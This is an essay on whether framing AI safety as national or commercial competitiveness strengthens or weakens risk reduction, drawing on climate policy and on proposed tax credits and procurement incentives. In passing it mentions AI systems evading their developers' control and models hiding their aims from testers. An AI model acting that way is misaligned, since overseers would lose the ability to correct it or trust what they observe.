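# Does Framing AI Safety as Industrial Competitiveness Strengthen or Dilute Risk Reduction?

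## What it means to frame AI safety as competitiveness

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, failure or behavior nobody intended. The older argument for it, like the argument for safety in aviation or medicine, is that the technology can hurt people, so its makers should accept limits. Governments, companies and legal scholars now often argue instead that safe AI will sell better, win public contracts and put the country that builds it ahead of its rivals. This competitiveness frame presents safety as a source of national or commercial advantage rather than as a limit on harm. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), a proposal to promote AI safety through the tax code, gives a very pure version of the frame, in which safety becomes "not a burden but America's decisive advantage".

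Risk reduction means lowering the probability or severity of harm. Bigger safety budgets, longer reports and more pledges are at best means to that end, so even if the competitiveness frame is popular and produces all three, it could leave the risk unchanged.

Climate policy is the usual comparison, partly because it has already shifted from limiting pollution towards building clean industries. The risks are also similar. According to an essay in the magazine Resources, both are global, may be irreversible, and include some chance of catastrophe. The essay borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument about climate, that an uncertain but possibly catastrophic outcome can justify strong policy even if it is unlikely. It also notes that the worst climate damage is decades or centuries away, while some AI experts describe catastrophes within several years. On that timeline, a policy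 that works by slowly building up an industry has much less time to work.

### The risks and the economics

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers need a measurable definition, so California's SB 53, a transparency law of September 2025, uses the amount of computing power spent on training. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. Because this threshold stays fixed as models advance, the law also requires a state department to review the definition every year.

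Misuse is the most familiar of the severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. A second risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. A third is an accident in a critical system such as a power grid or a bank, where an AI agent acting on its own can do damage before a person steps in. The evidence for these risks is uneven, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds misuse and critical-system risks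 among those that already show most clearly in incidents.

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

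Such an incident would mostly hurt people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, and the parties to the transaction have little reason to count it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used factory smoke as an example. The factory pays for its coal and its workers but not for the dirty air, so it makes more smoke than it would if it bore the whole cost. Pigou's remedy was a tax, and carbon taxes apply the same reasoning to greenhouse gases. Ideally, the tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that governments often cannot estimate this harm, and it is even harder to estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

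Industrial policy rewards activities the government wants more of. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) defines it as policy that explicitly targets the structure of economic activity in pursuit of a public goal. Its tools include subsidies, import protection, exemptions from regulation, training and land, usually with conditions attached. Green industrial policy, for example, builds domestic clean industries. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik warn that a policy can succeed in boosting investment in steel yet miss the problem if the market failure is in pharmaceuticals. A subsidy could likewise create a thriving industry of AI safety products without affecting the models most likely to cause a catastrophe.

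### Words, instruments and mandate

People use "framing" for at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The words are what advocates say to win support, and they can change quickly without any change in the law. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), the White House's science and technology policy director, recalled that Vice President Vance had tried in 2025 to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, found that the G7's 2025 statement on AI and prosperity does not contain the word "safety". Strictly, these are examples of governments dropping the subject of safety, whereas the competitiveness frame keeps the subject and offers a new reason to care about it. The examples don't by themselves count against the frame,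 though they do show the political climate in which its advocates have to work.

The instruments are the policies a government adopts. The competitiveness frame most naturally fits tax credits for safety research, preference for safer systems in public procurement, and support for a market in AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems to show whether people can trust them. But a government could also use the frame to defend a strict licensing law, by arguing that foreign buyers will trust licensed products.

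The mandate is the aim that takes priority when safety and growth conflict. A company has one in practice, whether or not it writes it down, and a public agency may have one set by law. An agency with a legal duty both to promote an industry and to police its safety has a dual mandate, and how it ranks the two duties can matter more than its title. The British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, but the new names alone do not show whether the institutes' mandates changed.

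A hypothetical case shows how far the layers can diverge. A company has told its government and its investors that safe AI is how the country wins. A week before a rival's launch, the company's new model fails a safety test by giving a novice usable help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The safety director and the head of sales both apply the slogan correctly but reach opposite conclusions. The safety director wants to hold the model back for two months, because the company's advantage is its reputation and one disaster would end it. The head of sales wants to release it now with a filter on the riskiest questions, arguing that if a less careful rival takes the customers, the country loses its lead in safe AI.

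Now suppose the delay would cost the company $200 million, and release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so anyone who counted everybody's losses would wait. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, say $50 billion, which makes its own expected loss only $50 million. It releases the model. A procurement preference worth $100 million, forfeited on release of a model that has failed the test, brings the cost of releasing to $150 million, which is still less than the cost of waiting. At anything above $150 million the preference changes the decision. A tax credit for safety research may have paid for the test that found the problem, but if the company keeps the credit either way, it has no bearing on the release date. (The sum also leaves out the rival. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, the delay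 removes only part of the risk.)

The pressure in the example is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. It also notes that many developers have made voluntary "if-then" commitments to apply specified safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. SB 53 gives these commitments some legal force by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, so the law would stop the head of sales only if the company's own framework did. The company may also revise the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

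An agency with the power to block the release would face the same choice. If its statute put public safety first, its officials would hold the model until it passed. Under a dual mandate that didn't rank safety and competitiveness, they would have to decide for themselves which came first, with no guidance from the slogan.

### Competitiveness is not national security

Officials tend to mention economic competitiveness and national security together. Brian Stone, then performing the duties of director of the US National Science Foundation, welcomed the government's 2025 AI Action Plan as a way to "advance economic competitiveness and national security", according to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the plan's reference to "a race to achieve global dominance", which could mean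 market share, military power or both.

Competitiveness is about who earns the money and holds the market, while security is about who can attack or coerce whom. The two can overlap. Juhász and colleagues, for example, count reduced dependence on foreign semiconductors as a security benefit, one that no single firm weighs when it chooses a supplier. But the two can conflict over exports. Selling advanced chips abroad brings in revenue and customers, but a security official may want to forbid the sale because those customers get the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats competitiveness separately from deterring dangerous AI projects and from denying chips and capabilities to malicious actors, although it also calls economic security crucial to national security.

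A purely commercial case for a safety measure fails once the measure costs more than it earns. Governments will pay for security at a loss, so a security argument can support strict restrictions that a commercial one cannot. But security arguments can also be used to remove restrictions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers conflate AI leadership with national security, they create an almost irresistible case against regulation, because a choice with several reasonable answers becomes a question of national survival. Part of its evidence comes from AI companies' responses to the US government's request for comments on the Action Plan. Those responses are good evidence of how companies argue, but weaker evidence that the argument is what defeats regulation.

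### Stronger or weaker than what?

Whether the competitiveness frame strengthens or dilutes risk reduction depends on the alternative. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel, who favours incentives for safety, asks whether "we [are] better off with these tools than without them", so his baseline is no policy. Critics usually compare the frame with a binding limit, a legal rule that forbids, caps or prices harmful conduct and carries penalties. Both sides can be right, because the frame can reduce risk more than no policy but less than a binding limit.

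On an illustrative scale, the risk of serious harm is 10 with no policy, 8 with incentives and 4 with a binding rule. If campaigners who reject the competitiveness frame have a probability *q* of winning the rule, and otherwise get nothing, the expected risk on their path is 4*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 − 6*q*. Incentives alone do better when *q* is below one third. But incentives may also change the chance of a later rule. If that chance becomes *r*, the expected risk with incentives is 8 − 4*r*. If *q* is one half, holding out for the rule gives an expected risk of 7, and the frame breaks even at *r* = 1/4. The frame could therefore halve the chance of a binding rule without raising the expected risk, but cutting that chance to one in ten would dilute risk reduction. This calculation ignores delay, which favours whichever path takes effect sooner.

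The rule in this comparison has to be one that a legislature might pass and an agency could enforce. Experts who took part in RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* showed little optimism about any of 11 categories of legal and policy measures, and grew more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them during the exercise. SB 53, which has company-written thresholds, is the kind of rule that exists. The "no policy" baseline should include the safety work that companies do without being paid or forced to, because subsidising work that would have happened anyway reduces no risk. It should also include voluntary agreements, such as the September 2026 White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

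### Three positions and where they part

Supporters of the frame argue that it strengthens risk reduction because it gives companies and governments self-interested reasons to do safety work they would otherwise skip. Critics argue that it subordinates safety to growth, because a government that values safety for its commercial return will give it up when the return disappears. Advocates of policy sequencing argue for starting with incentives so that binding limits become politically possible later. Someone can hold more than one of these views. Arbel, for example, defends incentives on their own merits and also expects them to make later mandates easier to adopt.

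Much of the dispute is about evidence. The climate record can help if we examine how green industrial policy affected emissions as well as factories, and whether it made pollution limits easier to pass. Another issue is whether safer AI models would displace dangerous ones, as electric cars can displace petrol cars, since they may instead be sold alongside them.

The positions also differ on whether markets reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) offers a theoretical model in which they do to some extent. In it, businesses that build on an AI system bear costs when the system is unsafe, so its provider can charge more for a safer one, and competition among those businesses generally raises safety investment. The paper does not model catastrophic risks, where the externality is largest.

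Another point of division is whether a safety mandate stays intact when it is reframed around growth, and the record of safety bodies that governments have given growth aims offers evidence on this. The last is rivalry between nations. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists competitive dynamics as a risk in its own right, since developers and states that race for advantage are more likely to release unsafe systems. Supporters of the frame want nations to compete to build the safest systems instead.

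## How climate policy moved from pollution control to green industry

Climate policy grew out of pollution control, which limits or prices emissions directly through standards, caps or taxes. Under the US Clean Air Act of 1970, federal officials set health-based limits on common air pollutants, and states had to plan how to meet them. In 1990 Congress capped power stations' total emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. It divided the cap into permits that companies could trade, so that plants able to cut emissions cheaply would do so and sell their spare permits to plants that couldn't. *"Big Push" Green Industrial Policy* (Jaakkola, van der Ploeg and Venables, 2023) notes that companies could fit fairly cheap "scrubbers" to existing plants. Many others switched to coal with less sulphur. Carbon dioxide has no equally cheap fix, so a tight cap on it threatens the use of the fuel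 itself and the livelihoods that depend on it.

The Kyoto Protocol, a treaty concluded in 1997, capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries at an average of about 5% below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, accepted no caps. Competitiveness was already a central American objection. Months before the treaty, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto.

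The European Union built a permit market, the Emissions Trading System, which opened in 2005. Dwyer's *Q&A* (2026), written for the climate news site Carbon Brief, explains how it works. The system caps emissions from power stations, heavy industry and some flights and shipping, which produce about 40% of the EU's total. Companies need one permit for each tonne they emit. They buy about 57% of the permits at auction and get the rest free, because governments fear "carbon leakage", the movement of production to countries with looser rules. For years there were too many permits and the price was too low to change much. The price then rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80 a tonne.

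The United States came close to a national permit market of its own. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. To win over utilities and other industries, its sponsors had promised them most of the early permits for free. The bill still fell short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate, whose leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote. The failure doesn't prove that a carbon cap could never pass, since unemployment was then above 9% and the fight over health care had used up much of the majority's goodwill. But it persuaded many American climate advocates to look for another approach.

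### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

Carbon pricing, which charges emitters for each tonne of carbon dioxide, is politically difficult because large emitters owe a lot while each person who benefits gains very little. At €80 a tonne, a steelworks that emits a million tonnes a year owes €80 million, which is reason enough to hire lobbyists and warn its workers about their jobs. If each tonne does €200 of harm, preventing all of it would be worth €200 million a year. But that is 2.5 cents for each of the world's 8 billion people, and much of the benefit would arrive decades later, so hardly anyone will campaign for it.

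According to *On Carbon Pricing and Mass Climate Movements*, a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, an economy-wide carbon price adds to the political difficulty, because it antagonises every polluting industry at once and gives other industries little to gain. Where carbon prices do pass, they tend to be low and to exempt powerful firms.

Taxpayers share the cost of a subsidy and few of them notice it, while the money creates companies and jobs that depend on the policy. Those companies and their workers then lobby to keep it. Jaakkola and colleagues say that subsidies typically cost at least as much as carbon prices but have the advantage that voters notice the cost less. They acknowledge that an industry will defend a wasteful subsidy as hard as a useful one, so they propose setting the conditions for ending support in advance and giving the decision to managers whom politicians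 cannot easily pressure.

### Germany, China and the cost of solar power

Germany began supporting green industry well before the American bill failed. A law of 2000 let anyone with solar panels sell the electricity to the grid at a fixed price for 20 years. The price began at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the cost of generating electricity from coal. According to Jaakkola and colleagues, the early support attracted investors, who gained political influence, which helped the industry survive later attacks from conventional utilities. The German case fits the point about hidden costs less well, because households paid for the guaranteed prices through a visible surcharge on their electricity bills until 2022, and the policy survived anyway.

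The economic argument for paying so much is learning by doing. As an industry's cumulative output grows, its workers and engineers find cheaper ways to make the product. The usual measure is the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. If unit cost is *C*₀ when cumulative output is *x*₀, then at output *x* it is *C*₀(*x*/*x*₀)^(−*b*), and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*).

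Assume a learning rate of 20%, which is roughly the historical figure for solar panels. Suppose that panels cost $1.00 per watt when the world has made 10 gigawatts of them, and that they must reach $0.50 to sell without help. The cost falls to 80 cents at 20 gigawatts, 64 cents at 40 and 51 cents at 80, and it passes 50 cents at about 86. A government that covers the gap on every panel until then spends about $10.7 billion in all, and nothing afterwards. If the learning rate is only 10%, however, the panels don't reach 50 cents until output is about 956 gigawatts, and the bill is about $79 billion. Halving the learning rate makes the policy more than seven times as expensive, and governments have to commit the money before they know the rate. (The historical rates are also only correlations. Research and cheaper materials bring costs down too, so a subsidy doesn't deserve the credit for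 every fall that follows it.)

Private companies would not make this investment on their own, because a firm that loses money on early panels can't stop competitors from copying what it learns. This spillover is also an externality, but a beneficial one, so governments have a reason to support young clean industries even where a carbon price already exists. The learning also crosses borders. German households paid for much of the early demand for solar panels, and Chinese factories came to supply most of it.

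China's government treated clean technology as an industry it wanted to lead. Local governments and state banks gave solar manufacturers cheap land and credit, and when foreign demand weakened, Beijing introduced a national guaranteed price for solar power in 2011. It subsidised buyers of electric cars from about 2009 until 2022, and for several years in the late 2010s it limited the subsidies to cars with batteries from approved suppliers, nearly all of them Chinese. *The Industrial Accelerator Act Is Too Weak, Not Too Protectionist* (Voet, 2026) concludes that China and South Korea built their battery industries through scale, subsidies and decades of state strategy, rather than simply inheriting an advantage. *The AI Revolution Mirrors the Green Transition* (Bauer and Wagner) credits China with a substantial lead in solar, wind and electric vehicles.

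Climate was only one of Beijing's motives. It also wanted to clean up city air, rely less on imported oil and overtake foreign carmakers whose strength was in petrol engines. China is therefore the best example of a country that built clean industries mainly for national advantage. But it also used compulsion, requiring carmakers from 2019 to earn a quota of credits by making electric cars or buy the credits from rivals, which made it more expensive to make only petrol cars.

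### The Inflation Reduction Act and the Clean Industrial Deal

The United States adopted green industrial policy on a large scale with the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022. The law gave tax credits to companies that generated clean electricity or made solar panels and batteries domestically, and up to $7,500 to buyers of new electric cars with final assembly in North America. Officials estimated the energy and climate spending at roughly $370 billion over ten years, although most of the credits had no cap. The law charged oil and gas companies for excess methane but put no price on carbon dioxide. Congress cut back many of the credits in 2025.

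A paper from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive American think tank, describes the Biden administration's climate policy tools as a move away from "a political economy of sacrifice" and towards production and shared gain. It also claims that this approach won broader political support than earlier climate efforts. The votes in Congress make that doubtful. Eight House Republicans had voted for the Waxman-Markey cap, while no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. The subsidies did keep the support of every Democratic senator, including one from the coal state of West Virginia, and a budget procedure allowed the bill to pass the Senate with 50 senators and the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

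Europe's fullest version of this approach is the Clean Industrial Deal, which the European Commission presented in February 2025 to make industry cleaner and more competitive. The European Parliament welcomed it by 381 votes to 173, and its *Resolution on the Clean Industrial Deal* (2025) lists industrial competitiveness and innovation before decarbonisation among the things the deal would strengthen. Some of the programme is now in place, including looser rules on state aid for clean industry. In November 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed on faster permits for renewables and power grids, according to the Council of the EU's *Grids package* (2026).

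The main law in the programme, the Industrial Accelerator Act, is still under negotiation. It was originally called the Industrial *Decarbonisation* Accelerator Act, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026), and much of the environmental content remains. *How European Is 'European'?* (Verellen, 2026) explains that the Commission's proposal of March 2026 would require at least 25% of the steel in the public purchases it covers to be low-carbon, and would set similar minimums for aluminium and concrete that are both low-carbon and of EU origin. But the proposal's headline target is to raise manufacturing from 14.3% of EU output in 2024 to 20% by 2035, rather than to cut emissions.

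Industry ministers debated the Act on 3 December 2026 (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)*, 2026). *Česko podpořilo otevřenější pravidla pro evropský průmysl* (Májek, 2026), a Czech report on the meeting, describes a dispute between "Made in Europe", which France favours, and "Made with Europe", a looser rule backed by Germany and the Czech Republic that would admit suppliers from trusted partner countries. Ireland, which chairs the talks, wants a deal by the end of the year. Verellen also calls the definition of "European" the most contested part of the proposal. The governments are arguing much more about who gets the business than about how clean the steel has to be.

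The industrial and environmental aims can also compete for the same money. Voet, who wants the Act to go further, reports that European-made solar power costs 14.5% more over its lifetime and considers the premium a fair price for jobs, tax revenue and secure supply. The premium may be worth paying, but a fixed budget would buy about 13% less solar power.

### Caps and prices stayed in force

Green industrial policy did not replace pollution control in most of the world. There were five carbon taxes and permit markets in 2005, according to Outlook Business' *Carbon Pricing Now Covers Two-Thirds of Global GDP*. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87, which cover just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions and raised more than $107 billion in 2025. The newest include schemes in India, Japan and Vietnam, according to Zawya's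 *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026). China opened a national carbon market in 2021. In the United States, California and a group of north-eastern states kept their carbon markets after the federal bill failed.

The EU even tightened its emissions cap after the American subsidies passed. The cap falls each year by a set percentage of a fixed baseline, so it eventually reaches zero. A 2023 reform raised that percentage from 2.2 to 4.3, and to 4.4 from 2028. At the start of 2026 the EU also began phasing in a charge on certain imports based on the carbon emitted in making them. A separate permit market for road transport and buildings is due in 2028.

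In July 2026, however, the Commission proposed slowing the fall in the cap to 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, and continuing some free permits until 2038 instead of ending them in 2034. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) presents this as "relief to industry" and argues that the old rate would take the cap to zero around 2040, sooner than EU climate law requires. Dwyer cites an estimate from the campaign group WWF that the proposals would allow 2 billion more tonnes of emissions. Member states and the Parliament still have to agree to the changes. They have already reached a provisional deal on a smaller measure that would give industry about 120 million more free permits by 2030, worth over €10 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU institutions agree new rules for free carbon allowances* (2026). The slower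 fall in the cap would allow more emissions, whereas free permits come out of the same cap and mainly change who pays.

Under the same review, the carbon market would fund subsidies. The Clean Industrial Deal's planned €100 billion Industrial Decarbonisation Bank would start with an estimated €30 billion from 400 million permits, or €75 each. If the carbon price collapsed, the bank's budget would too. This matters for anyone who wants AI policy to follow the climate example, because Europe added its incentives to a binding limit and they partly depend on it for funding, whereas US federal incentives came after a national cap had failed.

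### The economists who resisted

Many economists never accepted subsidies as an adequate substitute for a carbon price. They call it the "first-best" policy, the one a government would choose if politics were no obstacle, because it leads people to cut emissions wherever that is cheapest without officials having to know where that is. In 2019 thousands of American economists, including more than two dozen Nobel laureates, signed a public statement supporting a carbon tax that would return its revenue to citizens.

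Van den Bergh and Botzen (2020) make the case for carbon pricing in *Low-carbon transition is improbable without carbon pricing*, a reply to researchers who had called climate change a "system problem" too deep for prices to solve. They argue that a carbon price is itself systemic because it affects every decision in the economy. For example, a household that insulates its home may spend the savings on a flight. A carbon price discourages this by making the flight more expensive, while a subsidy for insulation does not. Subsidies for rooftop solar panels and electric cars also use public money, much of which goes to well-off households, while a carbon price raises money that governments can use to compensate people. Van den Bergh and Botzen agree that innovation needs its own support, so they object to using subsidies in place of a carbon price, not to all subsidies.

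Their political argument is weaker. They call carbon pricing "quite popular" because almost 60 jurisdictions had adopted it in some form. The number has since grown, but the average price is still only about $21 a tonne, a fraction of the EU's. Canada followed their recommendation to return most of the revenue from its consumer carbon charge to households, but still scrapped the charge in April 2025. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* (2026) attributes much of a 20% fall in the world's carbon tax revenue to that decision.

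Jaakkola and colleagues, themselves economists, agree that carbon pricing is central but think it "the wrong focus" in the short term. In their view, the economy can settle into either a fossil-fuel or a clean pattern, depending on what investors expect. If investors expect weak climate policy, they build coal plants, whose owners then lobby to keep policy weak. Large enough subsidies could change those expectations and make a higher carbon price possible later. The argument is theoretical, and it leads them to the odd claim that emissions in 2024 "do not matter much", even though a tonne emitted in 2024 adds as much to the cumulative total as a tonne emitted in 2040. Their better point is that one year's emissions are small beside those that a power station built that year will produce over 40 years.

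For the same reason, they would not rely on subsidies alone. They want governments to ban new fossil-fuel investment before there are owners to fight the ban. Suppose a refinery costs €100 million to build and will then earn €120 million above its running costs. Banning it before construction costs the investor €20 million in profit, but closing it once it is built costs the owner €120 million. Owners of existing refineries might support a ban on new ones, since it would protect them from competition.

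## The case that competitiveness strengthens AI safety

After the American carbon cap failed, many climate advocates asked Congress for money instead of limits. Supporters of the competitiveness frame want AI safety policy to start with money. Arbel makes the fullest case in *Catalytic Regulation* (April 2026). The title refers to a set of rewards for safer AI, which he hopes will start a change in the industry that outlasts the money. He argues that American policymakers see AI as a contest with China, and that the tech lobby has persuaded them that any rule handicaps American companies. A tax credit adds no compliance costs and delays no product, so a senator can vote for it as an investment in American leadership. On this view, a fiercer race even helps, because it strengthens the case for incentives while weakening the case for rules.

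According to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's companion tax paper, AI labs spend tens to hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety, because the gravest risks are externalities. Pigou would tax such harms, as with factory smoke. A tax credit instead pays labs to take precautions, making safety research more profitable while leaving the profitability of capability research unchanged. Since no lab loses money, labs have little reason to fight the policy.

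### Paying labs for safety research

The model for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which Congress passed because companies had little reason to develop drugs for diseases with few patients. It offered a tax credit, originally worth half the cost of clinical trials, and seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. Regulators have since approved hundreds of orphan drugs. Arbel stresses that drug companies were already rich, so the credit worked by changing how they spent additional money. He thinks AI labs need the same incentive, and cites OpenAI, which publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, by his account, provided 1% to 2%.

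A tax incentive for safety research would affect where a research director assigns one more team of engineers or cluster of chips. *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a lobbying memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% credit for companies that spend more on safety and security research than they did the year before, publish the findings and maintain a public policy for managing risk. The credit would expire after ten years.

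Suppose a lab spent $100 million last year and is considering $140 million. If a 25% credit applies only to the increase, the lab gets $10 million back and the extra work costs it $30 million. Taxpayers pay nothing towards the first $100 million, which the lab would have spent anyway. But a dollar spent this year also raises next year's baseline. A lab that plans to keep growing its safety budget gains 25 cents per extra dollar now and loses 25 cents a year later, so its only benefit is getting the money early. The general US research credit had a similar flaw in the 1980s, and in 1989 Congress stopped tying the baseline to a company's most recent research spending.

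The orphan drug comparison is weakest when it comes to judging results. A company that takes the drug credit still can't sell the drug until regulators accept that it works, whereas no regulator decides whether a piece of AI safety research has worked. The tax scholar Narotzki, reviewing an earlier draft of the tax paper, reports that it would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor can verify, such as alignment research and testing against attacks, and refine them as the field matures. That is more sensible than waiting for perfect measures, but it pays for effort rather than for lower risk. Labs might also relabel capability work as safety work, though Arbel considers this irrational for such modest sums. Even with a regulator in place, the drug subsidy may have overpaid. Eyal (2026), one of the tax paper's two authors, lists an article in progress called *Clawing Back the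 Orphan Drug Windfall*.

The tax paper also includes penalties, which Arbel's essay leaves out. Narotzki describes tax surcharges on companies whose systems cause foreseeable harm, and "recapture", in which the government takes back earlier tax benefits after a serious safety failure. The proceeds would fund independent research. How much recapture deters a company depends on what triggers it. The company in the earlier example gains $150 million by releasing a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. If it has collected $300 million in credits and would lose them only after a disaster, the expected loss is $300,000, or nothing if the disaster would bankrupt it anyway. If it would lose them for releasing a model that had failed a safety test, it would wait. But a surcharge on AI companies is a tax, and Congress would have to pass it over the objections that incentives are supposed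 to avoid.

### A discount for buyers of certified systems

A second credit, Arbel's "AI Safety Usage Credit", would go to customers. A business that chose a certified system might get back 10% of what it paid per token (a word or part of a word, the unit AI companies charge by). Certification would cover properties that customers may not pay for on their own, including resistance to attack, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that a model isn't hiding its aims from its testers. The certifier would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

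Suppose a business uses 50 billion tokens a year. An uncertified model costs $10 per million tokens, or $500,000 a year. A certified one costs $10.50, or $525,000, because its developer passes on the safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance of building a safe system instead of an unsafe equivalent. With a 10% credit, the business gets $52,500 back and pays $472,500, which is $27,500 less than the uncertified model costs. In general, a credit at rate *t* offsets a price difference of up to *t*/(1 − *t*), or about 11% for a 10% credit. If the certified model cost $12, a buyer who cared only about price would still choose the uncertified one.

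The credit benefits the certified developer by letting it charge more, up to $11.11 before this customer would leave. On a volume of sales worth $2 billion at the $10 price, the extra $1.11 brings in about $222 million a year, all of it from the Treasury. A safety measure that costs $150 million a year is then worth adopting to earn the certificate, but one that costs $400 million is not. This calculation also assumes that the certificate measures the risk the government cares about. If it mostly tests for reliability in office work, the developer will spend the $150 million on that reliability instead.

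Arbel hopes the credit would also influence foreign labs, since anyone selling to American customers could qualify. He says tax advantages for energy-efficient products led Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers to redesign what they sold. But tax advantages were not the only reason to redesign. The United States has also set mandatory efficiency standards for cars since the 1970s and for appliances since the late 1980s, and manufacturers had to meet those whether or not a customer claimed a credit.

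### Contracts, patents and medals

Government purchasing is the incentive most likely to affect a release decision, because an agency can tie a contract to a particular model. Under Arbel's proposed "AI Safety Charter", developers that demonstrated leadership in safety would get priority in federal procurement, faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance and access to government data for safety research. A chief executive deciding whether to release a model would then have to consider the risk of losing a contract. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed as a precedent. In that programme, the US government used its buying power to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, although manufacturers still needed a regulator's authorisation before anyone could receive one. He also cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War as proof that federal contracts matter even to leading labs. The dispute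 was over limits Anthropic had placed on military use of its models, so it also shows that a government customer may want fewer restrictions.

The patent proposal addresses a different problem, the weak incentive to share safety techniques. A lab bears the cost of inventing a better technique, but once it publishes, competitors can copy the technique for free. The lab may therefore keep it secret to protect its market position, which is bad for everyone exposed to the other labs' models. Arbel would let the inventor patent the technique but require it to license the patent to anyone on fair terms for a modest royalty. This would give the lab a reason to publish and let rivals use the technique. However, the royalty would make safety slightly more expensive for the companies that need to adopt it. Since a 2014 Supreme Court decision, US courts have also made many software methods hard to patent,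 and a patent commonly takes about two years to obtain, by which time the models have changed.

The last instrument is status. Arbel proposes a "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal", awarded to perhaps three organisations a year on condition that they publish some of their safety practices or tools. He also proposes a public leaderboard of solved safety problems. Researchers already compete for citations and benchmark rankings, so recognition could affect what they work on and which lab they join. He cites two government programmes as support. The Baldrige Award for quality comes with no cash prize, yet a study estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. Workplaces in a voluntary federal safety scheme have injury rates around 50% below their industry averages.

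Neither figure is strong evidence. The agency that runs the Baldrige Award commissioned the study, and the safety scheme admits workplaces whose injury rates are already low, so much of the gap probably existed before they joined. Arbel's claim that "prestige cannot be easily gamed" is also hard to reconcile with his observation that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. A leaderboard built on those benchmarks would reward developers for having the most capable model.

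### Trust as a source of market power

Arbel wants the government to create demand for safety. Nguyen, in *Assuring Intelligence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the demand already exists but buyers can't tell which systems are safe. A hospital that wants AI to triage patients at night can't inspect the model itself, and its insurers and board will ask who checked it. Independent testing, incident reporting and authentication standards would allow the hospital to answer them. Nguyen thinks the first country to put these measures in place will set the standards its allies adopt and earn higher prices for its products. He thinks it has about three years to do so, because large customers are now choosing suppliers they will keep for a generation.

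Nguyen expects unassured AI systems to sell where price matters most, and assured ones to sell in health care, finance, defence and critical infrastructure. China already requires approval of generative AI models before public release, but he doubts that a procurement officer in an allied country could use a Chinese state certificate to justify a purchase. American companies could therefore win the valuable part of the market by accepting outside scrutiny. He offers OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that spread quickly in January 2026, as a warning. Within days researchers found serious security holes and more than 230 malicious add-ons in its official registry, and businesses began to ban it.

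Nguyen's recommendations would cost little. He wants Congress to spend $50 million to $100 million a year on independent evaluation for defence, health and critical services. An independent board in the Commerce Department would collect voluntary reports of AI failures, and those who report would have legal protection. This follows the example of aviation, where American investigators publish the causes of crashes and pilots can report near misses in confidence. Nguyen says that airlines opposed reporting requirements at first, but that their safety records later became a competitive advantage.

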